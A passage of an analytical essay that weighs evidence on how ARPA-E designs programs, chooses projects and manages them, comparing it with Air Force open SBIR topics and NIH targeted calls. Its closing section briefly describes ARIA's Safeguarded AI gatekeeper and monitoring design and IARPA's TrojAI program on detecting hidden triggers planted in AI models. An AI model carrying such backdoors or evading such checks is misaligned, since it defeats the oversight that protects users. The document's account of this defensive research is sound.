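Suppose two applications to the same program both average 3.5, one with scores of 3, 3.5 and 4 and the other with 2, 3.5 and 5. Goldstein and Kearney's estimates imply that the second was about 14 percentage points more likely to be selected. Program directors seem to have looked for a champion, a reviewer who strongly favored the proposal, and to have cared little whether another reviewer disliked it. When Goldstein and Kearney dropped applications with fewer than three reviews, the preference for disagreement in general was no longer statistically significant, but the preference for a champion became stronger.

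Program directors also favored proposals that reviewers called "creative" over others with the same average score. A proposal was about 13 percentage points more likely to be selected if one of its three reviewers used the word. This evidence is weaker because only about 2 percent of reviews contained the word, and none of the other 14 words that Goldstein and Kearney tested clearly predicted selection once they took the score into account.

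Reviewers' ratings of impact and technical merit predicted selection, but their ratings of the team's qualifications had little or no relationship to selection. This fits poorly with the idea that program directors succeed by picking the right teams. However, the directors may have judged the teams for themselves, or most teams that reached this stage may have been good enough. The directors may also have been choosing ideas more than people.

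A program director also has to consider how the projects fit together. BEEST paid for new battery electrodes, new manufacturing processes and batteries that didn't use lithium. A director assembling such a mix might reject the second-best electrode in favor of the best manufacturing process, even if the electrode scored higher. Half of the reviewers in the study wrote six or fewer reviews each, so they could not have judged the whole set. When the mix matters, the director's judgment about individual projects depends on an earlier decision about which approaches to include.

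### Whether the promoted projects did worse

Goldstein and Kearney checked whether each finished project had produced a scientific publication, a patent application or some sign of commercial progress, such as private investment or a new company. The table compares promoted projects with the others, adjusting for program, type of organization and size of the initial award. Average scores determine which projects count as promoted. The ranges in the last column are rough 95 percent intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

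| Result by the end of 2015 or early 2016 | Share of all projects | Difference for promoted projects, in percentage points | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one publication | 45% | −5.5 | −20 to +9 |
| At least one patent application | 42% | +2.6 | −20 to +25 |
| Commercial progress | 32% | +3.1 | −14 to +20 |
| Any of these | 75% | +4.2 | −10 to +18 |

Goldstein and Kearney found no clear difference in average performance between promoted projects and others, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a large one. Promoted projects could have been anywhere from 20 percentage points less likely to 25 points more likely to yield a patent application. Their conclusion that promoted projects performed equally well on average is therefore somewhat too strong.

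Two of the 15 comparisons showed worse performance. Projects with a low minimum score (at least one reviewer had rated them poorly) were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application and 11 percentage points less likely to produce any of the three results. With 15 comparisons, one or two results like these could be due to chance. But program directors had chosen these projects despite a harsh review, and the critical reviewers may sometimes have been right.

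The larger problem is that Goldstein and Kearney could compare only funded projects. For every promoted project, the program director turned down one that scored higher, and nobody tracked what became of those applicants. The high-scoring projects in the comparison had also won the program director's approval, so the results suggest that a good score added little once a program director liked a proposal. We can't tell from them whether program directors chose better than the reviewers would have.

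### Changing course after the award

ARPA-E's program directors rate each project green, yellow or red every quarter. When a team misses a milestone, the director tries to learn why and may then lower, postpone or drop the target. If a team meets its milestones easily, the director may make the later ones harder.

Teams often carried out a different plan from the one they had agreed to at the start. At least 45 percent of projects had a milestone added or deleted, and 17 percent had such changes at least once a year. The share of projects whose milestones changed in any way is probably higher, because the agency's database did not separately record changes to a milestone's target or due date. On average, projects ran half a year longer and were $0.2 million larger than planned.

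This counts against the strongest version of the design view, that a good call largely determines what follows. But milestones belong to individual projects, and a team can change all of its milestones while the program's problem and targets stay the same. For example, when the stellarator team in BETHE switched from permanent magnets to superconducting coils, it was still trying to make an expensive machine cheaper.

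Frequent changes also don't show that the changes helped. A project rated red had about a one in three chance of a better rating the next quarter, but the program director may have rescued it, or the team may have solved the problem alone. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, found that ARPA-E's staff responded more to poor performance than to strong. Projects that the staff cut back were less likely to produce short-term results than projects that ended up a similar size without being cut. This could be because the staff recognized failing projects, which would save money, or because the cuts themselves did the damage.

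### When the program director leaves

If the program director who designs a program and picks its teams is also essential to managing them, projects should do worse when that director leaves. Because ARPA-E's program directors serve short terms, about 70 percent of projects had at least one change of director.

The National Academies found no relationship between a change of program director and either early termination or the project's final rating, after allowing for the type of organization and the project's initial budget and length. Teams whose director changed were more likely to apply for a patent.

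A supporter of the design view could say that the program no longer needed its program director, because the problem, the targets and the first milestones were in writing by the time the director left, and a competent successor could work from them. A skeptic could say that the individual program director matters less than ARPA-E's admirers claim, since another person can take over without any visible loss. The skeptic's reading is harder to reconcile with crediting active management to one gifted person than with crediting project choice, which was usually complete before the program director left.

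Neither reading shows that management is unimportant, because a program may do equally well under either of two directors and still need a director. The successors were also program directors, hired in the same way and with the same powers, and ARPA-E uses technical contractors partly to make these handovers smooth.

The finding is also less secure than it sounds. Program directors give the ratings, so new directors often rated projects they had inherited. The analysis adjusted for a project's planned length but not its final length. Projects that ARPA-E extended had more time to change program directors and to apply for patents, which could explain why the two were correlated. Projects that ARPA-E ended early had less time to change directors, which could hide some of the harm from those changes.

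### Choosing from the applicants who turn up

The best argument that design still matters is that program directors can choose only from the applicants their call attracts. In ARPA-E's open calls, about 2 percent of concept papers led to an award negotiation, compared with an average of about 11 percent in focused programs and about 30 percent in some of them.

Selection has a large effect on what an agency funds if it rejects 98 of every 100 ideas, but if it accepts 30, the wording of the call and the conversations before it have more influence on which ideas are considered. The selection rate among full applications reached 70 percent in one program. At that rate, even an adventurous program director choosing 7 of 10 applications can include at most 3 that ranked outside the top 7.

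Program directors also help create the pool of applicants. They introduce academics to possible commercial partners, and some of these people later apply together. A director who is good at finding strong teams may use that skill mostly before any proposals arrive, when it counts as program design. Taylor's ARPANET team, assembled before he awarded the contract, could be an example from DARPA.

A high selection rate doesn't prove that the design was good, though. It may mean that the call reached exactly the right people, or that few people wanted to answer it. The National Academies' figures don't show how strong the applicants were.

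### What these studies did not test

Goldstein and Kearney compared projects within the same program, so their main results can't show how much the choice of program matters. In one of their calculations, whether a project was promoted explained almost none of the variation in which projects published a paper, and adding the program raised the share explained to 16 percent. That increase is weak evidence that the choice of program matters. The applications came from 33 programs, and sorting 165 projects into nearly that many arbitrary groups would explain a similar share by chance. Researchers in some fields also publish more than those in others.

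Azoulay and colleagues propose that program design, project choice and active management each work better alongside the others, and that a funder who adopted only some of them would get less from each. Funding proposals that reviewers dislike, for instance, would be rash without the power to stop the projects that fail. No one has tested these interactions, which Azoulay and colleagues call "as yet unexplored." If they are right, the value of project choice depends on how well the agency designs and manages its programs, and no single ranking of the three would hold for every funder.

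The evidence also comes from a small group of people. Azoulay and Fuchs sat on the National Academies committee, and Goldstein and Kearney were its consultants, so the committee's report and the later papers don't independently confirm one another. Kearney also invests for a firm that backs some companies funded by ARPA-E.

Finally, Goldstein and Kearney's data stop early. ARPA-E had started 471 projects by the end of 2015, just over a quarter of its total so far. The case for letting program directors take risks depends on rare, very large successes, which might take decades to appear and would barely change an average. At least 173 companies have formed as a result of ARPA-E's projects and have raised $15.2 billion from private equity investors, according to *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns* (E&E News). The data end too soon to show whether the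 most successful of these companies began as projects that reviewers would have rejected.

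## The view that applicants should define the problem

ARPA-E staff usually decide which problem to fund before anyone applies. Some people think applicants should choose the problem instead. Program directors can only write calls about problems they know of, so a focused program leaves out ideas that nobody at the agency has had. It may also attract people who specialize in winning the agency's calls. Acquisition Talk's *Data on SBIR, open topics, and the defense industry* (2021), a post on a blog about military procurement, argues that once officials define a requirement, they search a narrow market and end up with small improvements from established contractors.

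### ARPA-E's open calls

ARPA-E started with an open call, published in May 2009, five months before the Senate confirmed its first director, Arun Majumdar. According to the National Academies, the Department of Energy was drafting calls for proposals while it was still hiring the agency's staff, so there was little time to design focused programs. The open call drew 3,700 concept papers for 37 places, which suggests that many people had energy ideas and nowhere obvious to send them, although a new agency with $400 million to spend during a recession would have attracted many applicants anyway.

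Now that ARPA-E has focused programs, its open calls can fund ideas that fit none of them or that come up after the relevant call has closed. Program directors can also learn from the proposals what they have overlooked. But these proposals are harder to compare. ARPA-E's early projects included solar collectors, car batteries, wind turbines and geothermal energy, and no single performance target applies to both a turbine and a battery.

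### The Air Force's open topics

The best evidence for letting applicants define the problem comes from the US Air Force. It takes part in Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), a federal program that has paid small companies to develop new technology since 1982. The Air Force used to publish lists of what it wanted, such as a conductive coating to replace the silver paint on aircraft. Officials worried that much of the money was going to "SBIR mills," firms that relied on repeat awards and had little interest in selling a product.

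In May 2018 the Air Force began adding an open topic to each round of calls, which let firms propose anything they thought the service might need. Open-topic winners received about $50,000 for three months' work, during which they had to look for a potential customer within the Air Force and report on whether their idea was feasible. Winners under a specified topic received $150,000 for nine months. Both kinds of winners could then apply for $300,000 to $2 million to build a prototype.

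*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) could compare the two kinds of topic because the Air Force judged them in the same way. Evaluators scored each proposal on its technology, team and commercial prospects, and the Air Force funded the highest-scoring ones until the money ran out. If a topic has money for ten awards, the firms ranked tenth and eleventh are probably much alike, but only the tenth gets an award. So if firms just above such cutoffs later do better than firms just below, the award is the likely cause.

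The main analysis covers 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. Howell and colleagues followed them until January 2023. The table gives the estimated effect of winning, in percentage points.

| Later result | Share of all applicants | Effect of winning a specified topic | Effect of winning an open topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense contract outside SBIR | 16.6% | −8.6 | +11.4 |
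| Venture capital | 9.2% | −0.6 | +11.8 |
| Patent | 11.2% | −8.7 | +8.9 |
| Patent of above-average originality | 3.6% | −1.4 | +7.0 |
| At least two SBIR awards | 3.1% | +9.3 | −0.7 |

The effects of winning a specified topic are hard to distinguish from zero, though some evidence suggests that these winners came back for more SBIR awards, as officials had feared. Open topics did better than specified ones on the first four outcomes. The differences are statistically significant, but their size is very uncertain. For defense contracts, the difference was 20 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 1 to 39. In a larger sample of 21,365 proposals going back to 2003, an open award raised a firm's chance of a defense contract by about 7 points, of venture capital by 11 and of a patent by between 9 and 10.

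These are large effects for $50,000. Howell and colleagues think the award helps because a firm developing something for civilian customers learns that part of the military wants it too, and can show investors this demand. Their example is Anduril, a military technology company that won its first federal contract through an open topic in 2019 and at least $756 million in further contracts by the end of 2023. But Anduril already had venture capital and had set out to sell to the military, so it would probably have succeeded without the award.

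### Whether openness or the applicants made the difference

The open topics attracted different firms. Almost 10 percent of their applicants had already raised venture capital, compared with about 2 percent of applicants to specified topics. Open-topic applicants were also more likely to be near San Francisco, Boston or New York. The open topics might simply have reached firms that would have made good use of any award.

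Howell and colleagues tested this by adjusting for each firm's age, size and technology, which barely changed the results. They also looked at 507 firms that had applied to specified topics before trying an open one. Winning the open award raised these firms' chance of a defense contract by about 15 percentage points and of a patent by 11. The effect on venture capital was about half as large as in the main sample and no longer clearly different from zero.

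They then compared the specified topics, using software to measure how much the proposals under each one varied. The effect of winning on patents was 6 to 7 points better in the third of topics with the most varied proposals than in the rest. This supports the case for broad calls, but the software measured the proposals rather than the wording of the topics, so a confusing topic that drew unrelated proposals would also have counted as broad.

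Together, these tests make it likely that openness itself helped firms win contracts and patents. The result for venture capital seems to depend more on who applied. Among firms up to about four years old, an open award raised the chance of investment by 22 percentage points more than a specified award did, but among older firms there was almost no difference.

Rathje worked for the Air Force, so the study is not fully independent. But it compares winning applicants with losing ones, which the retrospectives on ARPA-E's fusion programs do not.

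The study provides less evidence on whether open calls discourage professional applicants. Nearly all the firms that applied to open topics in 2020 had won no Air Force SBIR award in the previous three years, compared with about 60 percent of those that applied to specified topics in 2019. But the open topics were only two years old, so firms that specialize in SBIR awards had little time to adapt. In 2022 Congress required every part of the Defense Department with an SBIR program to run at least one open topic a year, which gives these firms a good reason to adapt.

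### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

A focused program works best if it can bring in people who were not already working on its problem. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much it costs to attract such people at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of biomedical research. Most NIH applicants choose their own topics, but the agency also issues targeted calls, each of which sets aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for a subject such as pediatric brain tumors.

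Myers measured how far each call was from a scientist's earlier publications. The method, which the National Library of Medicine also uses, scores the similarity of two documents, A and B, by the topics they share:

similarity = sum over all topics of (weight in A × weight in B)

A topic has more weight if it appears often in the document and less if it is common in the literature as a whole. So two papers about the Zika virus score as much more similar than two papers that merely mention cells.

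He then looked at who applied, and found that scientists were more likely to apply if a call was close to their own work or offered more money. Myers compared the strength of these two effects, allowing for how much competition applicants expected, to estimate how much more money would make up for a given distance between a call and a scientist's own work.

To move a scientist's next project one standard deviation further from past work, NIH would have to offer about four times as much expected funding (the size of the grant multiplied by the chance of winning it). Myers illustrates how small this step is with a team that had tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. The team's average next project, and projects one standard deviation closer to or further from its past work, would all still be about viruses: a dengue vaccine trial in monkeys, a DNA vaccine for the monkey equivalent of HIV, and a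 method for tracking genetic changes in viruses.

In an article for a general audience, *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), Myers estimated that a 30 percent change of direction costs about $4 million, far more than a typical NIH grant. Changing direction is expensive partly because a single piece of laboratory equipment can cost more than $100,000 and scientists spend years learning a specialty.

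Targeted grants changed what people worked on. Winners published more than losing applicants with equally good proposals, and their papers were closer to the subject of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years.

This is discouraging for a program director who hopes to fill white space with newcomers, because few researchers work near a neglected problem and those few are the most likely to apply. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being among the 1 percent of scientists closest to a call had about 100 times as much effect on applying as being at the 80th percentile. ARPA-E's experience with fusion fits this pattern, since the University of Washington group had been working on its Z pinch long before ALPHA.

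But ARPA-E can offer more than NIH. Its larger projects receive $2 million to $10 million, and concept papers have been about five times as likely to succeed in its focused programs as in its open calls. For an award of the same size, that means about five times the expected funding, slightly more than the fourfold increase in Myers's estimate. This comparison is rough. The odds in focused programs may be better partly because unsuitable teams don't apply, and engineers may find it easier than biomedical scientists to change subjects.

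Myers's results also weaken the case for open calls. If changing direction is so expensive, scientists free to choose will mostly propose work close to what they already do, and neglected problems will stay neglected. NIH staff told Myers that they used targeted calls to fill "portfolio gaps," areas of science where the agency had no active grants.

He has changed his view of whether targeting is worth the cost. In the working paper's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), he judged the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research to be about equal. In the published article, he concluded that targeted calls may more than repay their extra cost, because more productive scientists apply to them.

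### How far the Air Force result applies to ARPA-E

Defenders of focused programs can point out that the Air Force's specified topics were much narrower than most ARPA-E calls. An Air Force topic might specify a product, such as a replacement for silver paint, while an ARPA-E call might set a target, such as storage at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, that a team could reach with a battery or a tank of hot rock. An earlier study by Howell found strong benefits from the Department of Energy's SBIR grants, whose topics can be as broad as geothermal technology. A funder can therefore name a subject and still get good results, although the department's program also had more new winners, which may explain some of its success.

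This is a good answer to anyone who wants ARPA-E to give up focused programs, but it doesn't justify every target in them. SUPERHOT's long list of requirements resembles the Air Force's topics much more than DAYS's cost target does. Neither of Howell's studies tested numerical performance targets, so they can't show when a call becomes too specific.

The awards also differ. The Air Force asked firms to adapt something they were already developing for private customers, and the military was a huge potential buyer if the idea worked. By law, ARPA-E is supposed to pursue advances that industry is unlikely to make by itself, and its teams have no guaranteed customer. Howell and colleagues acknowledge that their results may depend on military demand. They point out that open topics had a larger advantage in winning defense contracts among firms outside the aerospace and defense industry (16 points,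 compared with 9 in the full sample). But those firms were still selling to the military, so this doesn't show what would happen without such a buyer.

The Air Force could also be less selective, funding nearly half the proposals in its open topics, whereas ARPA-E's open calls have led to awards for about 2 percent of concept papers. For the price of one $3 million ARPA-E project, the Air Force could make 60 open awards and see which firms found a customer. The size of the Air Force effects is therefore a poor guide to what ARPA-E would gain from more open calls. But Howell and colleagues attribute those effects to firms knowing of uses for their technology that officials have not thought of, and that could also be true in energy.

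Another objection is that an open call cannot get a scattered field to work on one problem. Thomas Insel, a former director of the National Institute of Mental Health, gave this as one reason for targeted calls, which he said could create integrated programs that might never come out of unsolicited proposals. BETHE's shared measurement teams are a good example. Howell and colleagues measured what an award did for each firm separately, so their study does not measure this advantage.

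The objection matters only if a problem needs several teams, since a single group with an unusual idea may need only money. Zap Energy received most of its ARPA-E funding through an open call. An agency can also hold an open call first and design a program around the promising proposals it receives. ARPA-E funded fusion projects through OPEN 2018 before it launched BETHE, though Hsu's idea for the program was older than those projects. A program director who relied only on this method would probably miss problems nobody was working on yet, because few researchers would change direction to propose work on them.

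## What the evidence can separate, and what would settle the question

If program design matters most, a good program should improve most of its projects, and results should vary more between ARPA-E's programs than within them. If project choice and management matter more, results should vary most among teams that answered the same call. Supporters of open calls predict that the same applicants will do better on a problem they choose than on one an official specifies. The Air Force study supports this prediction, but its firms had a military buyer, which ARPA-E's teams lack.

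Even a large gap in outcomes between programs would not prove that design caused it. Each ARPA-E program has its own technology, starting year and market, and usually one founding director, so no two programs differ in design alone.

### Gaps between programs and within them

An invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose an evaluator scores every finished project from 0 to 10 and calculates the variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread. The variance between programs is 2, and the variance among projects within a program is 8. Programs then account for this share of the variation in results:

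2 ÷ (2 + 8) = 20 percent

Part of that 20 percent comes from the technology's prospects. A battery program might outscore one on crop roots because the chemistry was closer to working, or because carmakers wanted batteries that year. Suppose expert ratings from before the programs began explain 1.2 of the 2 points. The remaining 0.8 points, or 8 percent of the total, still reflect both the design and the talent of the person who wrote it.

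The calculation can also understate the importance of design. If the best program directors take on the hardest problems, the difficulty of those problems may offset the benefits of good design. If ARPA-E designed all its programs equally well, design would explain none of the variation among them, even if it made every one better than an ordinary research program.

Chance makes small programs look more different than they are. With ten projects per program in the invented example, luck in individual projects would add 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8 to the variance of the programs' average scores. An evaluator who took those averages at face value would estimate the variance between programs as 2.8 instead of 2.

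In their 2017 technical assessment, the National Academies found that patenting varied widely among ARPA-E's programs. About 60 percent of BEEST's car battery projects had produced a patent, as had more than a third of the projects from OPEN 2009, the agency's first open call. Most programs had produced none. Differences in age probably explain much of this variation, because ARPA-E's projects took four years on average to yield a patent and most had started less than four years earlier. BEEST was also small. If it had about ten projects, luck alone could easily have moved its rate to 40 or 80 percent.

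A program's subject matters too. The National Academies found that 19 percent of ARPA-E's electricity storage projects attracted follow-on funding, compared with 9.5 percent of all its projects. BEEST and GRIDS, a program on storage for the power grid, were among the best at producing new companies or attracting more money. Investors' interest in batteries may explain their success as much as anything ARPA-E wrote in the calls.

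### What the network study adds

*People, Places & Things* (Price, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compares the structure of whole programs. It starts from the "impact sheets" ARPA-E published on 61 projects in 23 programs and links each project to its researchers, organizations, papers and patents. Only 15 of the 1,056 researchers (1.4 percent) appeared in more than one program, compared with 62 of the 324 organizations (19 percent).

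Low overlap in researchers between programs is weak evidence that program directors bring new people to each problem, since few battery chemists would also study crops anyway. A better test is whether the researchers were new to the problem. In the National Academies' review of 63 storage projects, 50 built on significant earlier work that was already public, and in 25 of those the project leader's own institution had done that work. ARPA-E often moved an existing idea forward. That is useful, but it is weaker support for the claim that its calls create new fields.

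Price and colleagues also counted recurring patterns of links, such as three or more people sharing a paper or patent, or one project producing both a paper and a patent. Programs on similar subjects tended to have similar mixes of patterns, so differences in structure may reflect the technology more than the program director's design. Price and colleagues make no causal claim, and they warn that the impact sheets may overrepresent successful, mature projects. The 61 projects are a small share of those ARPA-E had funded, and are probably more successful than average.

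Their data suggest one way to separate the effect of a program's design from that of its director, which is to compare programs run by the same person. Tim Heidel ran ADEPT, GENI and Solar ADEPT, and according to the National Academies he also ran SWITCHES, a program on power transistors. If all of one person's programs did well, the person would be a more likely explanation than any single design. But Heidel's programs all dealt with electrical equipment, so his skill would be hard to distinguish from the prospects of that field. A director may also run a program that somebody else designed.

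### ARPA-E compared with the rest of the department

Only a comparison with other funders can show an advantage that every ARPA-E program shares. According to ITIF (2018), a Washington think tank, Goldstein and Narayanamurti found in 2017 that ARPA-E's projects were five times as likely as the Department of Energy's other research projects to produce both a patent and a scientific paper. The National Academies used a related analysis by Goldstein, which compared ARPA-E with the Office of Science and the Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy (EERE) and excluded projects led by national laboratories.

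| Result | ARPA-E | Office of Science | EERE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awards with at least one paper | 44% | 27% | 18% |
| Awards with at least one patent | 13% | 2% | 5% |
| Funding per patent | $8.2 million | $18.1 million | $28.4 million |

Goldstein then controlled for the size, length and year of each award and the type of organization that received it. ARPA-E's lead over the Office of Science in papers disappeared, because it had come from ARPA-E's larger and somewhat longer projects. ARPA-E still led EERE, and its awards had three times the odds of producing a patent that EERE's had.

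This is good evidence that ARPA-E can support science and invention at once. But it is weak evidence about the effect of program design, because ARPA-E's projects also had program directors who chose them freely and managed them closely. The offices also have different missions, so an EERE award to improve an existing product may succeed without producing anything to patent.

Patent counts are also easy to inflate. Norm Augustine, who chaired the committee that proposed ARPA-E, said in Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone* (2020) that some researchers file four or five patents where one would do, to impress a funder or a boss. Goldstein's data partly address this concern. ARPA-E's patents contained more claims than those of either office, and other inventors were more likely to cite them than to cite EERE's, so the agency was not simply producing more patents of lower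 quality.

### What happened to the first startups

In *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (2020), Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues followed 25 companies that won ARPA-E awards in 2010. They compared these companies with startups that ARPA-E had encouraged to submit full applications and then rejected, startups that EERE had funded, and other clean energy startups. The sample contained 1,287 companies, all five years old or younger in 2010.

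Goldstein and colleagues found that the ARPA-E companies later filed successful patent applications at about twice the rate of similar companies (plausible range 1.5 to 3.2 times), after adjusting for each company's age, field, earlier patents and earlier venture capital. Rejected applicants filed no more successful applications than other startups, so the kind of company that applies to ARPA-E does not explain the difference.

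Commercial results were less impressive. ARPA-E's companies had no clear advantage over other clean energy startups in survival, venture capital raised, or the chance of being bought or going public. The venture capital estimate was very imprecise, ranging in the closely matched sample from 30 percent less than similar startups raised to five times as much.

The startups ARPA-E funded did better than the rejected applicants, but mainly because the rejected applicants did badly, raising only about a quarter as much venture capital as comparable startups that had not applied. This matters for the National Academies' second evaluation. Lowry reports that companies ARPA-E selected gained more patents and follow-on funding than applicants it turned down. In the 2020 study, ARPA-E looked commercially successful when its startups were compared with rejected applicants, but not when they were compared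 with other startups.

A defender of ARPA-E could say that its applicants were working on riskier technology and that the award brought the winners up to the normal level. Or ARPA-E may have turned down the weaker companies. Before the awards, 56 percent of the winners had raised venture capital, compared with 18 percent of the rejected applicants. Goldstein and colleagues adjusted for this difference, but not for everything a program director can learn from a proposal. They say they cannot separate the effect of choosing good companies from the effect of helping them.

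Program design partly determined which companies were in the study. Nine of the 25 worked on energy storage, largely because ARPA-E had launched two battery programs, and only one worked on solar power. EERE funded eight solar startups the same year. When Goldstein and colleagues adjusted for each company's field, they compared battery companies with other battery companies. This makes the test of the award fairer but leaves out any benefit from ARPA-E's design decision to favor batteries over solar.

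ARPA-E objected that the study left out companies that grew out of university research the agency had funded, such as the battery maker QuantumScape. This was a serious omission for judging the agency as a whole, because all 20 new companies the National Academies counted came from universities. Goldstein replied that she could fairly compare only companies that already existed when they won their awards.

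In 2020 David Danielson, by then at an investment firm that had backed ten of ARPA-E's startups, proposed judging the agency by its rare large successes. He counted three companies worth over $1 billion each and $8.5 billion together, against $3.3 billion in total ARPA-E funding. This measure suits an agency that expects most of its projects to fail, but three companies are far too few to show whether good programs, good choices or good management produced them.

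The second evaluation reports a broader effect. According to Grist, an environmental news outlet, about 40 percent of ARPA-E's grants led to "crowding in," in which other companies copy a technology after one startup shows that it works. Supporters of program design would expect this because they think a program can advance a whole field, but an unusually good project from an open call could also attract imitators. The evaluation is also not fully independent, since ARPA-E paid for it and the National Academies disclosed conflicts of interest for two committee members.

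### Whether something else limits the results

All three views assume ARPA-E's results depend mainly on how it designs calls, chooses projects or manages them. But earlier federal successes also had large budgets, decades of support, a radical vision and a built-in customer. ARPA-E's budgets are smaller and its support is shorter, and nobody is obliged to buy what its teams invent. Without enough money, time or buyers, even an excellent program may produce prototypes that are never widely used. Papers, patents and private investment don't reveal this problem, because they come before the benefits Congress wanted, such as lower energy imports and emissions.

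Natron Energy's failure illustrates the argument. The company developed sodium-ion batteries with ARPA-E's support, including $19.9 million in 2020 from SCALEUP, which helps past winners prepare for commercial production. In 2024 it announced a $1.4 billion factory in North Carolina. It could not find investors and closed in 2025, which Grist attributes to weaker interest in electric vehicles after the 2024 election. The factory would have cost about three times ARPA-E's annual budget, which was $460 million in both fiscal 2024 and 2025, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025).

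ARPA-E's defenders accept much of this. Arun Majumdar, its first director, told Physics Today that "ARPA–E's job is not to create businesses" but to do research that might eventually support new industries. He wanted the government to create demand through a carbon tax, regulation or its own purchases. Augustine thought the agency's budget should be three times as large. Addison Stark, a former acting program director, said ten years was too short to judge energy technology.

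Majumdar's reply is reasonable, but it implies that the number of new companies is a poor measure of how well ARPA-E does its job, so the agency needs other evidence of success. The second evaluation recommends increasing SCALEUP's annual funding from roughly $40 million to $120 million, which would help with money but wouldn't supply a customer.

The lack of a guaranteed buyer affects every program, so by itself it can't explain why some do better than others, but it can hide the differences. If nearly every new battery company fails because it lacks a factory, an excellent battery program and a mediocre one will produce similar numbers of surviving companies. Technical results would be a better way to compare them.

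### Tests that could separate the causes

The cheapest test would use projects ARPA-E has already funded. Its 63 storage projects came from three focused programs and two open calls, which received roughly equal amounts of money. The National Academies reported 115 papers and 22 patents for all 63 projects together. If the results were separated by program and call, and adjusted for age and type of organization, researchers could compare specified and open problems within one technology. With so few projects, only a large difference would be convincing, and differences between the applicants could still explain it.

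EERE offers another comparison because, when Danielson ran it from 2012, it adopted several of ARPA-E's methods for choosing and managing projects but had less freedom to invent programs. If its projects then began to produce papers and patents at ARPA-E's rate, much of that output would be due to those methods. Researchers already have award records and patent data for both, but they would have to account for other changes, including the end of the 2009 stimulus money.

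A more direct study of program design would compare the ideas that became ARPA-E programs with those the agency considered and dropped. Researchers would list every idea that reached a workshop, note which ones became programs, and track papers, patents and new companies in each field for a decade. Since ARPA-E presumably drops the weaker ideas, outside experts should rate the original proposals without knowing which went ahead, so that researchers can compare ideas with similar ratings. The study would measure what having a program adds, including its projects and management, but would not isolate the value of a particularly good design.

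To test the targets themselves, ARPA-E could issue 20 small calls and draw lots to decide which ten would include numerical targets. Suppose each call funded eight projects and the scores varied as in the invented example. The average score for a call would have a variance of 2 + 8 ÷ 8 = 3. The uncertainty in the difference between the two groups of calls would be:

standard error = √(3/10 + 3/10) ≈ 0.77 points

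If targets changed the average score by about 2.2 points, the experiment would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. Doubling the number of projects in each call would lower this detectable change only to 2.0 points, while doubling the number of calls would lower it to 1.5. The experiment therefore needs many calls, and even the smaller version would involve 160 projects. At up to $1 million each, those projects could cost nearly half of the agency's 2026 budget.

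Those calls would attract different applicants, which is part of what targets are meant to do. To find out whether targets also help a given group of applicants, ARPA-E could select teams through an open call, then draw lots to decide which teams receive targets from the agency and which write their own. Independent specialists would need to measure all the results in the same way, or teams with easy targets would look the most successful.

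ARPA-E could also publish each program's results against its original targets. GRIDS aimed for grid storage at an investment cost below $100 per kilowatt-hour. The National Academies report that every GRIDS project had produced a patent, a paper or some sign of commercial interest, but a team could do any of these without coming close to the cost target. For each program, ARPA-E could list the target, the best verified result, who measured it and why other teams fell short, much as former staff have done for BETHE. The second evaluation similarly recommends that the agency communicate what it learned from projects that missed their milestones.

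Publishing such results might tempt program directors to set easier targets. ARPA-E could discourage this by asking outside experts, before each program began, how likely the teams were to meet its targets. A program that met a target the experts had given a 20 percent chance would then earn more credit than one that met a target everyone expected it to reach.

Much of the necessary information exists. The calls contain the original targets, ARPA-E's internal records include reviewers' scores and changes to milestones, and Goldstein and colleagues released an anonymized version of their startup data. But Price and colleagues also needed to know what became of rejected proposals and what funded teams did after their awards ended, and they found no public record of either. Startups are easier to follow because their patents, investments and closures can be traced. If ARPA-E rejects a university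 group that later does the work with other money, outsiders may never connect that work to the rejected proposal unless the agency names unsuccessful applicants.

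## AI safety programs that have been designed this way

At least two government agencies have picked an AI safety problem in advance and built a program around it. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), whose founding chief executive was Ilan Gur, the early ARPA-E program director, runs Safeguarded AI. The program aims to provide mathematical guarantees about what AI systems will do. It runs until the end of 2027, and ARIA has already abandoned much of the original plan. In the United States, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies, ran TrojAI, a now-finished program on finding hidden triggers that attackers have planted in AI models.

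### The problem ARIA chose

ARIA expects a program to pursue something that is unlikely to happen without the agency, which is close to ARPA-E's test for white space. David Dalrymple, the software engineer who designed the £59 million Safeguarded AI program, has spent five years working out how mathematics could make AI trustworthy, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page. He seems to have brought the idea with him, as program directors often do at ARPA-E.

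*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the program's founding thesis, begins with the limits of ordinary safety testing. Developers ask a model a finite set of questions and count the unsafe answers, or they pay skilled people to provoke it into misbehaving. These tests can find problems, but when a model passes, developers still know little about how it will respond to prompts nobody tried. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that covers every plausible starting condition, and he found very little research on how to get one. Most people in the field thought it was impossible, or too slow and too limited to be worth pursuing.

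His proposed solution is a "gatekeeper," a system that lets an AI act only within limits that people have agreed on. Suppose an AI is going to balance supply and demand on an electricity grid. Engineers, with help from other AI systems, first write a mathematical model of the grid and define the harm they want to avoid. They train a controller, and an AI then searches for a proof that the controller meets a specification such as:

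if A is true at time t₀, the probability of B at time t₁ is at most p

Here A might be "the grid is within its normal limits" and B "a city loses power." A small, simple program checks the proof and rejects any invalid step, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it. If the checks fail while the system is running, a backup controller with worse performance but stronger guarantees takes over.

The proof applies only to the model of the grid, so a storm that the engineers left out of the model could still cause a blackout. Dalrymple therefore wanted human experts to audit the models and wanted software to monitor the real grid for signs that it was diverging from them.

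### Consultation and targets

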